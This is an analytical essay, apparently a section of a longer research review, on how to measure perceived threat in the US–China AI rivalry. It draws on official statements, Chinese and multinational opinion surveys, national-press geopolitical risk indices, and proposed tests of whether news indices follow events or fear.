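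Official alarm can diverge from policy as well. In July 2026 President Trump accused China of interfering in the 2020 election, while the two governments were reportedly planning AI talks for that September. *Trump's China Threats Don't Match His China Policy* (Palmer, 2026) treats the accusation as one example of a wider mismatch between his threats and his policy. Official speech can also understate the perceived threat, since a president who wants a trade deal has a reason to play down a threat he privately takes seriously.

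Confidential surveys offer a partial check on official statements. The Pentagon's strategy puts speed ahead of caution, but only 2 per cent of IST's respondents strongly prioritised speed over safety and 27 per cent leaned that way, while 32 per cent favoured safety. IST's respondents did not write the strategy, so the gap may reflect differences between people rather than between public and private opinion. A proper test would compare what the same officials say in public and in confidence.

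Defenders of official speech as evidence can reply that a public commitment shows what a government is prepared to act on, whatever its members believe. A president who has called Chinese AI a grave danger will find it harder to approve chip sales to China a month later. Exaggerated warnings can also affect policy. Chivvis and Miller fear that Congress may go further than is well reasoned and cause a harmful escalation, and China would have to respond to the resulting laws even if legislators privately doubted the threat. Exaggeration is also indirect evidence of other people's fears, since warning about China would win few votes if no voter or colleague took the danger seriously.

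The reply is strongest for commitments that require a sacrifice. Lin and Ralston describe the same principle in diplomacy, where a promise is more credible if a state with worse intentions would not make the sacrifice it requires. A legislator gives up almost nothing by making a speech, and little more by sponsoring a bill that will never pass. Voting for an export ban that will hurt employers in one's own district is much better evidence. Even then, legislators can have other motives. A senator may support $110 billion for research because some of it will go to universities in his state.

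Officials' incentives to exaggerate vary with elections, budget deadlines and trade negotiations, so exaggeration can distort the trend in the threat they describe as well as its level. A researcher could compare each official's statements in the weeks before a budget vote with those from the rest of the year, and treat a rise that recurs before each vote as exaggeration to win funding. Statements by former officials would provide another comparison, but many of them go on to work for defence or technology companies, where they may still have a financial reason to exaggerate.

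## Measures from China and other countries

Almost every series described so far records what Americans say or what American newspapers print. These series cannot substitute for Chinese ones, because each side in a race may fear the other to a different degree and at different times.

The two publics also disagree about China's intent, one of the two factors in Singer's formula. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* reports that 78 per cent of Americans think China wants to play a dominant role in the world, compared with 41 per cent of Chinese. Someone who doubts that China seeks dominance may well see American chip controls as an attack rather than a precaution.

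Caldara and Iacoviello calculate all 44 country versions of the GPR from American newspapers, so these versions do not measure how China or other countries see the risk.

### What Chinese respondents fear

The most detailed published survey comes from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. For its *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), the center surveyed 2,000 adults online in July and September 2025. Respondents rated how threatening 17 dangers were to China, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

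| Danger to China | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Strategic competition with the United States | 3.60 |
| International financial or economic crisis | 3.30 |
| Technological blockade and decoupling | 3.28 |
| The situation in the Taiwan Strait | 3.23 |
| Use of AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 3.05 |
| Uncontrolled general or superintelligent AI | 2.86 |
| Nuclear war | 2.66 |

Two of these dangers concern AI, but neither refers to a particular state. A respondent worried about AI in nuclear weapons could be thinking of the United States, terrorists or an accident in China. The item on a technological blockade relates more closely to the AI rivalry, since American export controls on chips are an obvious example. However, it also covers other technologies.

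The blockade item also suggests that the two publics may fear different things. American pollsters ask about harm from China's AI, but Chinese respondents may be more afraid that the United States will stop China from developing its own. A pollster who translated the American question and swapped the countries' names would miss that fear.

Only 8 per cent of respondents to the Tsinghua survey chose technological competition as the most important factor in China's relationship with the United States, while 52 per cent chose economic and trade interests. About 79 per cent agreed that the United States was trying to contain China's development, but that belief may have little to do with AI.

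Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities about AI, though not about the rivalry, and found that 80 per cent expected AI to do more good than harm. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Taiwan, Chips, and the War in Ukraine* (2026) summarises a Tsinghua report in which Chinese experts ranked external threats by likelihood, consequences and manageability, and put the Taiwan Strait first. If it were repeated every year with a separate entry for American AI, this ranking could become a Chinese counterpart to the American expert surveys.

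### Did Chinese feeling improve or worsen in 2025?

The Tsinghua researchers found that average favourability toward the United States rose from 1.85 out of 5 in 2024 to 2.38 in 2025. *Threat and Opportunity* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) found the opposite trend in a survey run by the Carter Center and Emory University, which asked people to rate their feeling toward the United States from 0 to 100. The average fell from 37 in July and August 2025 to 34 in a round that ran from late October to January 1, 2026. The share who agreed that the United States threatened China's national security rose from 61 to 73 per cent.

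Both trends could be real, because the Tsinghua comparison ends at about the time the other begins. A third survey supports an improvement in mid-2025. Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, in *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, report telephone interviews with 1,002 adults for the Chicago Council and the Carter Center between April 25 and June 16. The share who called the United States a friend of China was 13 per cent before the two governments announced a trade deal on May 12 and 20 per cent afterwards.

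The published figures imply that roughly half the interviews came before the deal. Allowing for the survey's weighting, a change must exceed about 6 points to be significant, so the 7-point rise only just qualifies. People who answered in May and June may also have differed from those who answered in April.

The Tsinghua increase may partly reflect a change in the answer options. In 2025 the researchers added "neutral" and "don't know" to some questions, and a new middle option can raise a low average even if nobody feels any warmer. For example, if 70 per cent of people would choose 2 and 30 per cent would choose 4, the average is 2.6. If a third of each group switches to a new option of 3, the average rises to 2.73. The researchers adjusted their older figures for the change, but no adjustment can recover how people would have answered if given different options.

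The 12-point rise in the share who felt threatened is far above the threshold of about 3 points for random samples of that size. But Zeller and colleagues used quotas rather than random selection, and they describe the summer round of 1,428 people as a pilot. They also changed the Chinese wording slightly, dropping a particle that can suggest the threat had already taken shape. This probably changed few answers. If the rise is real, Chinese alarm was growing around the time that, according to the Sinica Podcast talk, the American mood towards China began to improve.

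Comparing percentages with different bases can create a false trend. Kafura and colleagues found that 57 per cent of respondents considered a conflict over Taiwan a major threat and 55 per cent said so of economic competition. In the later round, Zeller and colleagues found that 83 per cent named Taiwan and 80 per cent named economics and trade as areas in which the United States was a threat, but they asked only the 73 per cent who already saw the United States as a threat. As shares of all respondents, the later figures are about 61 and 58 per cent, so most of the apparent increase disappears.

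### Sampling and political caution

Telephone and online surveys in China reach different people. The telephone survey completed one interview for every 92 of its 91,806 randomly generated mobile numbers, so those who took part may have been unusually willing to discuss politics with a stranger. The online surveys match the population on characteristics such as age, sex and region, but exclude people who never join a survey panel. Answers may also vary with income. In the Carter Center and Emory survey, only 42 per cent of the small highest-income group regarded the United States as a threat.

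Kafura and colleagues warn that respondents may censor themselves, though they note that other organisations have found similar patterns. The effect of self-censorship on the results is hard to predict. Criticising the United States carries little risk in China, so cautious people may exaggerate their hostility when the government is hostile and understate it when the government wants a deal. Part of the change after May 12 could therefore reflect a shift in what seemed safe or proper to say.

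A list experiment could help to separate caution from belief. Half the respondents would see three harmless statements and report only how many they agreed with. The other half would see the same three and a fourth, that the United States threatens China's security. If the averages were 1.5 and 2.1, the difference would imply that about 60 per cent agreed with the fourth statement, without anyone having to admit it. If 73 per cent agreed when asked directly, the direct question would overstate the belief by 13 points. But the margin of error could easily be 7 points, even with 1,250 people in each half.

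### Who leads, according to 15 countries

In June 2026 Politico reported a much broader survey, by the research firm Public First, of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that respondents in 11 of the countries were more likely to name China than the United States as the leader in AI. The exceptions were the United States, Japan, India and Vietnam. In Germany only 23 per cent put the United States first.

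takoekino.pro's *Китай обходит США в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026), a Russian translation of an article from the technology site Futurism, gives figures for some of the other countries.

| Respondents in | United States leads | China leads |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 51% | 24% |
| Mexico | 36% | 49% |
| United Kingdom | 26% | 44% |
| Canada | 27% | 40% |
| France | 27% | 40% |

The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes a "clear majority" for China in all 11 countries, but in at least four of them China had only a plurality. The American result also differs sharply from Pew Research Center's finding from the same month that only 12 per cent of Americans put their country ahead when they could also answer "equal" or "not sure".

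An earlier Public First poll for Politico is not comparable, because its question was about technology in general and few people seem to have avoided choosing a country. *Глобальную технологическую гонку выигрывает Китай, показал опрос* (2026), a report on the poll by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, states that in February 54 per cent of Canadians and 53 per cent of Britons thought China had the most advanced technology.

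The June question, like the American questions about who is ahead, does not measure fear. GZERO Media (2026) reports that just over a third of Public First's respondents ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, which put it ahead of geopolitical rivalry. Their common worries about AI were job losses, loss of human control and misuse by bad actors. Respondents' trust in AI models did not match their views of which country is ahead. They most trusted models from their own country, followed by Japanese and then American ones, while Chinese models drew both strong trust and strong distrust.

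The survey's 15 countries did not include China, so it covers only one side of the rivalry, plus countries outside it. Public First has asked every year since 2024 whether AI will make life better or worse, and it could build a useful series by asking the question about leadership every year too.

### The Bank of Spain's indices

Researchers can also compare countries using newspapers. In *Geopolitical risk*, Alonso-Alvarez, Bukina and colleagues (2026) present monthly indices of general geopolitical risk for 34 countries, including China, Russia, India and Iran, based on each country's own national press. They translated the GPR's search terms into 15 languages and applied them to articles in the Factiva archive.

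Four more indices for each country, published quarterly, are meant to show where the danger comes from. Banco de España's *General and Bilateral Geopolitical Risk (GPR) Indices for 34 Economies* lists the four sources as Russia, China, the Middle East and North Africa, and a "Western Bloc" of Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. To build these indices, the economists search only articles that Factiva has tagged with a particular place.

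Because of the grouping, the measures for the two sides of the AI rivalry are not equivalent. One series measures the danger from China in the American press, but the nearest Chinese equivalent covers the whole Western Bloc. A quarrel between China and the European Union over electric cars could raise the Chinese series if the articles also mentioned sanctions and the military.

A place tag also does not identify who is threatening whom. An American article about new US sanctions on Chinese weapons makers would carry the tag for China and count as danger from China, even though the United States imposed the sanctions. The language-model index by Iacoviello and Tong handles this better because it gives each country a role.

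Many articles carry several tags, so the countries' shares can add up to more than 100 per cent. Suppose that, of 100 articles about foreign dangers, 45 mention only Russia, 40 mention only China and 15 mention both. Russia's share is then 60 per cent and China's is 55 per cent, which add up to 115 per cent. In *Rethinking GPR*, an earlier study of six countries, Alonso-Álvarez, Diakonova and Pérez (2025) avoid this by counting each combination separately. They find that references to China in the American press have quadrupled since 2003 but still make up a smaller share of foreign dangers than references to Russia. They attribute part of the increase to technological competition.

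The six-country study also checked its indexes against existing ones. Its copy of the original GPR, built from Factiva, has a correlation of 0.82 with the original. The index from American newspapers has a correlation of 0.99 with the benchmark, while those from other countries diverge considerably. For the larger database, the economists ran statistical tests and matched the peaks to known events. These checks are reassuring about wars but offer little help with AI, because the search terms miss fears of losing an "arms race".

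Translation introduces its own errors. *Geopolitical Risk Perceptions* (Bondarenko, Lewis and colleagues, 2023), which the Bank of Spain's economists extended, used Russian synonyms for "war" but had to drop one of the most popular, a word for "struggle", because Russian newspapers use it mostly about sport. The Russian index was about twice as high as the English-language one, but the researchers caution that the difference may come from the language rather than the danger. It is therefore safer to compare changes over time within one country than levels in different countries.

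Their results also show why local newspapers are worth using. Between 2002 and 2021, the English-language index had a correlation of only 0.43 with the Russian index and 0.05 with the Ukrainian one. In January 2022, a month before Russia's full-scale invasion, the Ukrainian index rose steeply, while the other two rose much less.

### Reading a state-controlled press

The Bank of Spain's economists chose sources that reflect each country's prevailing narratives. In China the government largely sets those narratives, so a Chinese index may measure what officials want people to fear.

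Russia used to have a sizeable independent press, which makes it a rare place to test how much this matters. Bondarenko and colleagues built one index from ten state-controlled outlets and another from ten independent ones. Both captured major events such as the 2008 war with Georgia, but the state-controlled index was generally lower and less variable. State media may have understated dangers, or independent outlets may have exaggerated them to show their opposition to the government. By the time of the study, the authorities had banned nine of the ten independent outlets or labelled them foreign agents, so nobody can continue the comparison on the same terms.

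Unexpected rises in the state-controlled index nevertheless accounted for 17 per cent of the fluctuations in Russian output over the following two years, compared with 6 per cent for the independent index and 1 per cent for the English-language one. Bondarenko and colleagues suggest that state media concentrate on dangers that matter to the government's decisions, though they acknowledge that state media may simply reach more people. If the first explanation is right, an index based on state-controlled newspapers could be a fairly good guide to what the government is preparing to do, even if it reflects public fears poorly.

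If the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of China's Communist Party, ran more front-page articles about American chip controls, that would be good evidence that the party wanted to draw attention to the subject. The articles might also precede new spending on Chinese chips or frighten readers, but to establish either, a researcher would need to compare the number of articles with later policy and with opinion polls.

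State newspapers can also present the rivalry as good news. *Global Times*, a tabloid from the *People's Daily* group, covered the Pew survey in which more Americans put China ahead in AI. Its article, *Pew survey shows Americans see China as more advanced on AI*, treats the result as recognition of China's progress. It also reports that American men and women "tend to support China's advancement in AI", although Pew had asked who was ahead, not whom people supported. A count of Chinese articles that mention both AI and the United States would include this one, even though it expresses pride rather than fear. The article is also in English and so aimed largely at foreigners, which is a reason to build any Chinese index from Chinese-language editions.

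Control of the press matters for the opinion surveys as well, because about 81 per cent of the Tsinghua respondents learn about other countries from news reports. The Center for International Security and Strategy tested this by giving some respondents a news report about trade between the two countries before they rated the United States out of 100. Those who read a negative report gave the United States 35 on average, compared with 41 for those who read no report. A positive report raised the rating to 48 and a neutral one to 50. A burst of hostile coverage could therefore lower ratings of the United States for a while, and a survey taken that week would record the drop as a change in opinion.

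### Do any of these isolate AI?

None of these measures combines the three things that a series on the AI rivalry needs: AI, a named rival and expected harm.

| Measure | About AI | Names a rival state | About harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua survey, AI items | Yes | No | Yes |
| Carter Center and Emory survey | No | Yes | Yes |
| Public First survey | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bank of Spain indices | No | China and Russia only | Yes |

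Filling the gap would be inexpensive. Pollsters in both countries could ask respondents how likely the other country is to use AI to harm theirs in the next ten years, and how serious the harm would be. They could ask the same about the other country's attempts to hold back AI in the respondents' country, to measure fear of a blockade as well as fear of an attack. Since Chinese and American respondents may use the same scale differently, researchers should compare whether each country's answers rise or fall over several rounds. If Chinese fear of a blockade rose after each new American export control, and American fear of an attack rose after each Chinese advance, the two series would record the security dilemma Scharre worries about.

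## Do the series follow perceived threat or events?

A news index may rise after a new American ban on chip sales to China because people have become more afraid, or only because newspapers reported the ban. Alarming events alarm people, so the distinction often makes little practical difference. It matters when fear and events diverge, for example if alarm grows in a year when little happens, or fades while the rival is still building weapons. Nobody appears to have tested this question for AI, so the best evidence comes from indices of war and terrorism.

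### A model of coverage

The amount of news about an AI arms race plausibly depends on four things:

coverage = a × events + b × perceived threat + c × publicity − d × competing news

Events are what governments, armies and companies have done. Publicity is advertisements, press releases and campaigns by people who gain from talk of a race. Competing news, such as an election or a war elsewhere, takes up space and reporters' time. The weights a, b, c and d determine how many articles each term adds or removes.

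In the invented figures below, each column gives a contribution in articles per 10,000.

| Month | Events | Perceived threat | Publicity | Competing news | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40 | 20 | 5 | −5 | 60 |
| February | 10 | 50 | 5 | −5 | 60 |
| March | 10 | 20 | 35 | −5 | 60 |
| April | 40 | 50 | 5 | −35 | 60 |

The count is 60 in every month, even though perceived threat contributes two and a half times as much to it in February as in January. An analyst who has only the count would have to work out four numbers from one.

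Counting events separately isn't enough to tell whether newspaper coverage follows events or perceived threat. Suppose an analyst finds that each new event adds eight articles. Reporters may write eight articles about each event while perceived threat stays the same. Or they may write two, while the event raises perceived threat by three points and each point leads to two more articles about worried senators and generals (2 + 3 × 2 = 8). The newspaper data would look the same in both cases, so the analyst also needs a measure of perceived threat from outside the newspapers, such as a poll.

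An event can also increase coverage and make its tone more alarmed without involving a foreign state. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* examined 5,846 articles from the year centred on the chatbot's launch. Media attention to AI rose tenfold in the six months after the launch, and articles linked AI more closely with danger. An index of AI fears that didn't separate out fear of foreign states would have risen sharply, although the cause was an American company's product.

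Competing news may be the least troublesome of the four. Caldara and Iacoviello checked whether natural disasters, Olympic Games and presidential elections push geopolitical stories out of the papers, and found no spurious fluctuations in their index. But an AI rivalry is a smaller subject than war, and editors may drop it more readily when other news breaks.

### What the Geopolitical Risk index shows

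The correlation between the GPR's threats and acts series is 0.59 since 1900 and 0.45 since 1985. In the later period, each series accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other, so the two differ substantially.

Caldara and Iacoviello compare the index with the worldwide death rate from war and terrorism, which does not depend on how much space newspapers give to a conflict. The death rate has a correlation of 0.83 with the acts series but only 0.46 with the threats series. The acts series evidently follows real violence, while the threats series also follows something else, which could be fear or could be events that kill nobody, such as an ultimatum or a naval blockade. Much of the relationship between deaths and the index as a whole comes from the two world wars, and the relationship weakens after the 1950s.

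The two series can diverge widely during a crisis or war. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 caused the third-largest jump in threats since 1900, but it is not among the five largest jumps in acts. During most of the First World War, acts stayed high while threats were subdued. Europeans and Americans were still afraid in 1916, but newspapers probably wrote less about what might happen next because they had battles to report. The threats series therefore tracks articles about future danger, which can be scarce even when fear is high.

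The years after 1945 offer some evidence that the index also reflects perception. It has been higher in almost every year since the Second World War than in any year between the wars, although deaths from conflict have stayed comparatively low. Caldara and Iacoviello suggest that the world wars made people more attentive to the risk of armed conflict. Nuclear weapons also meant that a future war could be far worse, so some of the extra attention may have been a response to greater danger.

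The same ambiguity affects the rise after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A statistical test shows a lasting upward break in the index that month. Caldara and Iacoviello write that the change could reflect a greater risk of war and terrorism or a greater public perception of it, and they leave the question to future research. They also warn that the index may miss slow developments, but this matters less here, because a danger that people recognise only in hindsight should not raise a measure of perceived threat at the time. The omission would be an error only if people were already worried and newspapers had no event to report.

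Another result suggests that events drive fear more than the reverse. In a statistical model of the years 1986 to 2019, an unexpected rise in acts led to a sharp rise in threats, while an unexpected rise in threats led to only a small, brief rise in acts. However, the model assumes that when both series rise together, acts are responsible. Caldara and Iacoviello had a good reason to assume this, since the opposite assumption would make it hard to isolate cases like the Cuban crisis, but their assumption partly determines the result.

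Their defence of newspapers as a source also favours the events explanation. They found that coverage of murders, hijackings and nuclear tests closely follows how often these happen. This is evidence against the suspicion that editors invent alarm to sell papers, but it also suggests that newspapers mostly report what has happened, which makes them less useful for measuring fear.

### Indices that fade with attention

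Jiménez, Sarasa-Flores and Ugarte-Ruiz (2026), economists at the Spanish bank BBVA, make a more general criticism in *Assessing Structural Geopolitical Risk*. They argue that news-based indices swing with actual events and then fade as the public loses interest, even if the underlying danger remains. Their alternative measures each country's risk from domestic conditions, such as political polarisation, the rule of law and military spending, rather than from news. It also includes the same conditions in other countries, giving more weight to those that are nearby or ideologically distant. The worldwide figure has risen steadily since the early 2000s and by 2025 had reached the levels of the late Cold War.

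The criticism is fair if the aim is to measure danger, but an index of perceived threat should fall when people stop worrying, even if they are wrong to stop. The problem for such an index is that readers may keep worrying after reporters stop covering the threat. The structural index does not solve this problem, because a country's military budget and courts can stay the same while its neighbours become much more afraid. An AI version built from chips, data centres and defence budgets would similarly measure capability and leave out what anyone thinks of the rival's intentions.

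Surveys of American companies in China suggest that concern can outlast a peak in newspaper coverage. The US–China Tension index peaked in March 2020. But in the American Chamber of Commerce's annual surveys, cited by Rogers and colleagues, firms ranked tension between the two countries third among their business challenges in 2019 and 2020, and first in every year from 2021 to 2024. The ranking could have risen partly because other problems became less pressing. Still, these firms' concern probably didn't peak when the newspaper index did.

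In *Geopolitical risk and economic policy uncertainty*, Ortiz (2025), another BBVA economist, proposes measuring the tone of articles as well as counting them, because indices based on counts alone assume that concern rises and falls with coverage. BBVA therefore treats risk as rising only if coverage grows while its tone stays negative or neutral. This would exclude a burst of articles about a successful summit, but not a gloomy report on a chip company's lost sales, so it would only partly separate perceived threat from events.

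#### "Virtual" or "real" tension

In *Is It Virtual or Real?*, Yenilmez and Kantar (2026) distinguish "real" tension, which comes from policies, from "virtual" tension, which comes from market speculation. They tested the US–China Tension index for speculative bubbles and found no significant ones, even during the 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic or the first year of the full-scale war in Ukraine. They conclude that lasting geopolitical shocks drive the index and that financial markets treat the tension as a genuine risk.

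Bubble tests generally look for a period in which a series grows because it has already been growing. For example, an index that rises by 10 per cent a month because of the previous month's rise goes from 100 to 110, 121 and 133. The absence of this pattern does not show why a series moves. Public fear could climb slowly for years without forming a bubble, and repeated military clashes could produce explosive growth. The index is also based on newspaper articles rather than prices, so its shape is weak evidence of what investors believe. Yenilmez and Kantar test for speculation, which leaves open whether the index follows perceptions or events.

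Rogers and colleagues are more cautious about their own index, writing that it "can, in theory, measure public perceptions" to the extent that news coverage reflects and shapes readers' opinions. Their separate series for actions and uncertainty give some idea of how events and perceived threat might differ. The actions series stayed high throughout the trade war of 2018 and 2019. The uncertainty series jumped in August 2008 and March 2020, when disputes intensified without immediately leading to new barriers. But events also occurred in those months, such as the dispute over the pandemic.

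### AI has no count of war deaths

The comparison with war deaths is informative because deaths are definite events that can be added up. The AI rivalry has no equivalent event to count. A researcher could list several kinds of acts, but each kind has its own difficulty.

| Candidate act | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | American chip rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024 | Governments adopt them partly because they feel threatened |
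| Relaxed controls | Later loosening of the American rules | Coverage may rise while officials' fear falls |
| Military deployments | AI-guided weapons entering service | Secrecy can delay the news by months or years |
| Model releases | DeepSeek R1, January 20, 2025; Kimi K3, July 16, 2026 | The actors are companies, and the importance of a release may emerge only later |

It is also unclear how to weigh different events against each other, such as a model release and a chip ban. Conflict researchers often use the Goldstein scale, which gives each type of event a fixed score for how hostile or cooperative it is. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) averages the severity of hostile events and gives more weight to those between large economies. Its series rose with the trade war and technology restrictions between 2017 and 2021, while the GPR stayed flat. The two series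 have a correlation of only 0.28 worldwide. The GPR's keywords concern military danger, so it could stay flat even if Americans were worried about Chinese technology.

A similar scale for AI would be worth building, but someone would have to score how hostile events such as chip bans and model releases are. If they scored DeepSeek highly because it had alarmed Washington, the scores would include the perceived threat they were supposed to exclude. The scores should therefore reflect features such as the number of chips affected or the model's performance.

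The list of AI acts should not come from newspapers either. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares monthly events in ACLED, a database of political violence and protest, with coverage in GDELT, a database of online news, for 22 conflict zones between January 2020 and February 2026. It finds a gap between the two, but ACLED itself draws partly on news reports and misses more events where the media have less access. A list compiled from front pages would have the same weakness, and it would correlate with a news index partly because both came from the same articles. Official rules, procurement records and companies' release notes would be better sources.

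#### Export controls are both events and products of fear

Chip controls are government actions with definite dates, but they also reflect perceived threat, because their purpose is to prevent harm that officials expect. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) cites the American announcement of 2024, whose title refers to restricting China's ability to make advanced semiconductors "for Military Applications". An analyst who treated the announcement purely as an event and subtracted its effect on coverage would also remove evidence of American fear.

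The controls can also make fear appear to start later than it did. If American officials became alarmed in March, spent the summer drafting a rule and published it in October, a news index would jump seven months after their perception of the threat changed.

Research on tariffs offers a parallel. Zeng, Wells and colleagues (2022), in *Bilateral Tensions, the Trade War, and US–China Trade Relations*, measured tension by how far negative words outnumbered positive ones in 11,287 news articles published between 2002 and 2019. During the trade war, higher American tariffs on Chinese goods followed a rise in political tension. At its peak, the effect was more than three times that of a similar rise in economic tension. This fits the idea that hostile perceptions produce policy. But the president threatened tariffs months before they took effect, and newspapers reported those threats, so negative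 coverage could precede a tariff without helping to cause it.

A partial solution is to classify acts by who carried them out. When the subject is American fear, a Chinese model release or weapons test can serve as an outside event. An American chip ban is a product of American fear, so it counts as an outside event only when the subject is Chinese fear. The separation is imperfect because a ban may also persuade ordinary Americans that China must be dangerous, but it would at least keep an analyst from judging a government's alarm by that government's own reaction.

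Relaxed export controls need their own category. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls, and they see less secrecy and less control of technology than in the nuclear arms race. Each loosening can still produce many articles, including warnings from people who oppose it. A count of "export control" stories would then rise just as official policy reflected less fear.

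### Three tests

In at least three situations, a series that mainly follows events should behave differently from one that follows perceived threat.

| Test | If the series follows events | If it follows perceived threat |
|---|---|---|
| Timing around dated events | It jumps with the event and falls when reporters move on | It stays high for as long as polls show greater concern, and may rise before the event |
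| Agreement with polls | It has no relation to polls once events are taken into account | It rises and falls with polls even when events are similar |
| Months without events | It stays near its usual low level | It still varies, in step with polls |

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied any of these tests to fear of another state's AI. Several have applied similar tests to related subjects, and their difficulties are instructive.

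#### Timing around dated events

A sudden jump in an index after an event could reflect either the event or a rise in perceived threat, because fear can rise overnight. The decline afterwards helps more to distinguish them. Suppose an index rises from 100 to 180 in the week a Chinese model is released, then loses three-quarters of that increase within a month, falling to 120. If a poll finds that concern about Chinese AI rose from 50 to 60 per cent and is still at 58 per cent a month later, concern has lost only a fifth of its increase. The index would then be following news of the release rather than the fear it caused.

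Even the date of the event can be uncertain. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) finds that share prices moved mainly between January 24 and 27, although DeepSeek published R1 on January 20. Investors reacted after seeing the first adoption figures and outside analyses, so a study of only the two days after the release would have found little. Prices moved almost at once after the release of Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, in July 2026, but that week also brought company earnings, a wider fall in semiconductor shares and renewed escalation in the war between the United States and Iran. Taboga therefore only describes the falls in share prices and does not estimate how much of them either release caused.

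The market falls also show that an index can change by the same amount for different reasons. The S&P 500 fell by 1.5 per cent in both periods. In January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia fell by 17 per cent, apparently because investors thought that cheaper AI would need fewer chips. In July 2026 Nvidia fell by only 4.6 per cent, while the Chinese AI company Zhipu fell by 35 per cent at the prospect of a new competitor. Neither pattern looks like fear of the Chinese state. Two equal jumps in a news index could likewise have different causes.

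*Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) is the closest thing to a timing test on AI. It uses posts from 17 communities, including AI researchers, artists and political scientists, collected between January 2025 and August 2026. Mentions of DeepSeek peaked at the release of R1, then fell to a low, flat level, as the events explanation predicts. Mentions of Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, rose in early 2026 before either of the dated events that the study associates with the rise, and stayed high. One of those events was a backlash over Claude's military use. A rise before the events might reflect a change in perception, though it could also mean that more people had started using Claude.

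Huynh and colleagues also try to separate a direct response from imitation. In their model, the rate at which a user who has not yet joined the discussion does so is

rate = μ + β × number of followed accounts now discussing it

where μ is the pull of the event itself and β is the strength of spread through the network. Communities with a strong direct response did not always have a strong tendency to spread the discussion. A newspaper index could borrow the idea by distinguishing articles that report an event from later ones that respond to other articles. But the study counts every post that contains the word "deepseek", whether it expresses alarm, admiration or a question about installing the software.

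A comparison group would make the timing test more convincing. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* studies how often programmers copy software projects in the weeks around a policy event, and uses projects that don't involve large language models as the comparison group for those that do. For perceived threat, a researcher could compare coverage of Chinese AI with coverage of another country's AI, such as Japan's. If both rose equally after a Chinese release, the increase would probably reflect interest in AI rather than fear of China.

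#### Agreement with polls

A simple correlation between an index and a poll is not enough, since events may move both. A partial correlation measures what remains after allowing for events:

r(index, poll | events) = (r_IP − r_IE × r_PE) ÷ √[(1 − r_IE²)(1 − r_PE²)]

where r_IP is the correlation of the index with the poll, r_IE that of the index with events and r_PE that of the poll with events. Suppose the index and the poll correlate at 0.6. If events correlate at 0.8 with the index and 0.7 with the poll, the partial correlation is only 0.09, and nearly all the agreement comes from events. If events correlate at 0.5 with each, it is 0.47, which suggests that the index contains information about fear that a list of events does not.

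If events cause nearly all changes in fear, removing the effect of events also removes most of the variation in fear. A low result would therefore not prove that the index fails to track fear, and the test can support the perception explanation more easily than refute it.

It also requires a long series of polls. Even a partial correlation of 0.47 would need about 20 readings to be statistically significant. The best American question about fear of Chinese AI has only two comparable readings. The Chicago Council has asked about China for much longer, but its question is not about AI.

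Huang, Cook and Xie (2020) provide a model for the work in *Large-scale Quantitative Evidence of Media Impact on Public Opinion toward China*. They used a language model to classify the tone of 267,907 articles about China in *The New York Times* from 1970 to 2019, and combined 101 American surveys into a yearly series of opinion of China. Two features of the coverage, positive articles about Chinese culture and negative ones about Chinese democracy, explained 54 per cent of the variation in opinion the following year. For example, their formula predicts a score of about 0.24 for 1994, and the actual score was 0.22.

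The researchers looked for the combination that fitted best, which makes the match less impressive. Eight topics, two tones and at least two possible years gave them 32 or more candidates to explain fewer than 50 yearly values, so some would have fitted well by luck. A better test would choose the formula using the years up to 2000 and then check how well it predicted the rest. Huang and colleagues say their analysis is not causal, and they do not separate the influence of coverage from that of events. The tone of articles on Chinese culture was the best single predictor, which suggests that the surveys measured general liking for China more than fear of it.

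Researchers can also compare opinion just before and just after an event, which doesn't require a long series. If a company released a major Chinese model during a survey, the pollster could compare people who answered before the release with those who answered after it. Researchers in China made this kind of comparison around the trade deal of May 2025. Several such comparisons would begin to show whether large jumps in coverage go with large jumps in concern, though a single one would not validate an index.

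#### Months without events

If an index moves only in response to events, it should stay about the same in months without one. Suppose that over two years an index stays between 95 and 105 in the ten months without a listed event and reaches 160 in the others. The index then mostly tracks events. If it instead ranges from 90 to 150 in those ten months, something other than the listed events must be moving it.

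Most researchers look for events that explain the peaks in a series. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, studied 7,787 articles in *The Wall Street Journal* that contained both an AI word and a risk word. Their share of the newspaper's articles rose from 0.31 per cent in 2016 to 7.70 per cent in 2025. Shen divided the coverage into four series and traced the peaks of one, labelled "misinformation", to news such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, American executive orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments. This is good evidence that policy events can move an AI news series. But researchers can find an event to match almost any peak, so studying peaks alone cannot show whether the series would also move without one.

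A rise in the same series need not mean more alarm. Shen interprets its jumps as signs that AI policy was becoming clearer. If that is right, news full of words such as "risk" and "danger" increased when governments did something reassuring. The same could happen with the AI rivalry, since news coverage of an agreement between Washington and Beijing to limit military AI would describe the dangers it was meant to prevent.

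Quiet months are hard to identify because the choice depends on which events count as major. Huynh and colleagues used seven events over 19 months, which would leave at least 12 months without any. Their list does not include the release of Kimi K3, which coincided with a 3.1 per cent fall in the Nasdaq 100. A longer list might leave no quiet months, because AI companies release models so often. The researcher would have to set the threshold for a major event before looking at the index, then repeat the test with a stricter threshold and a looser one.

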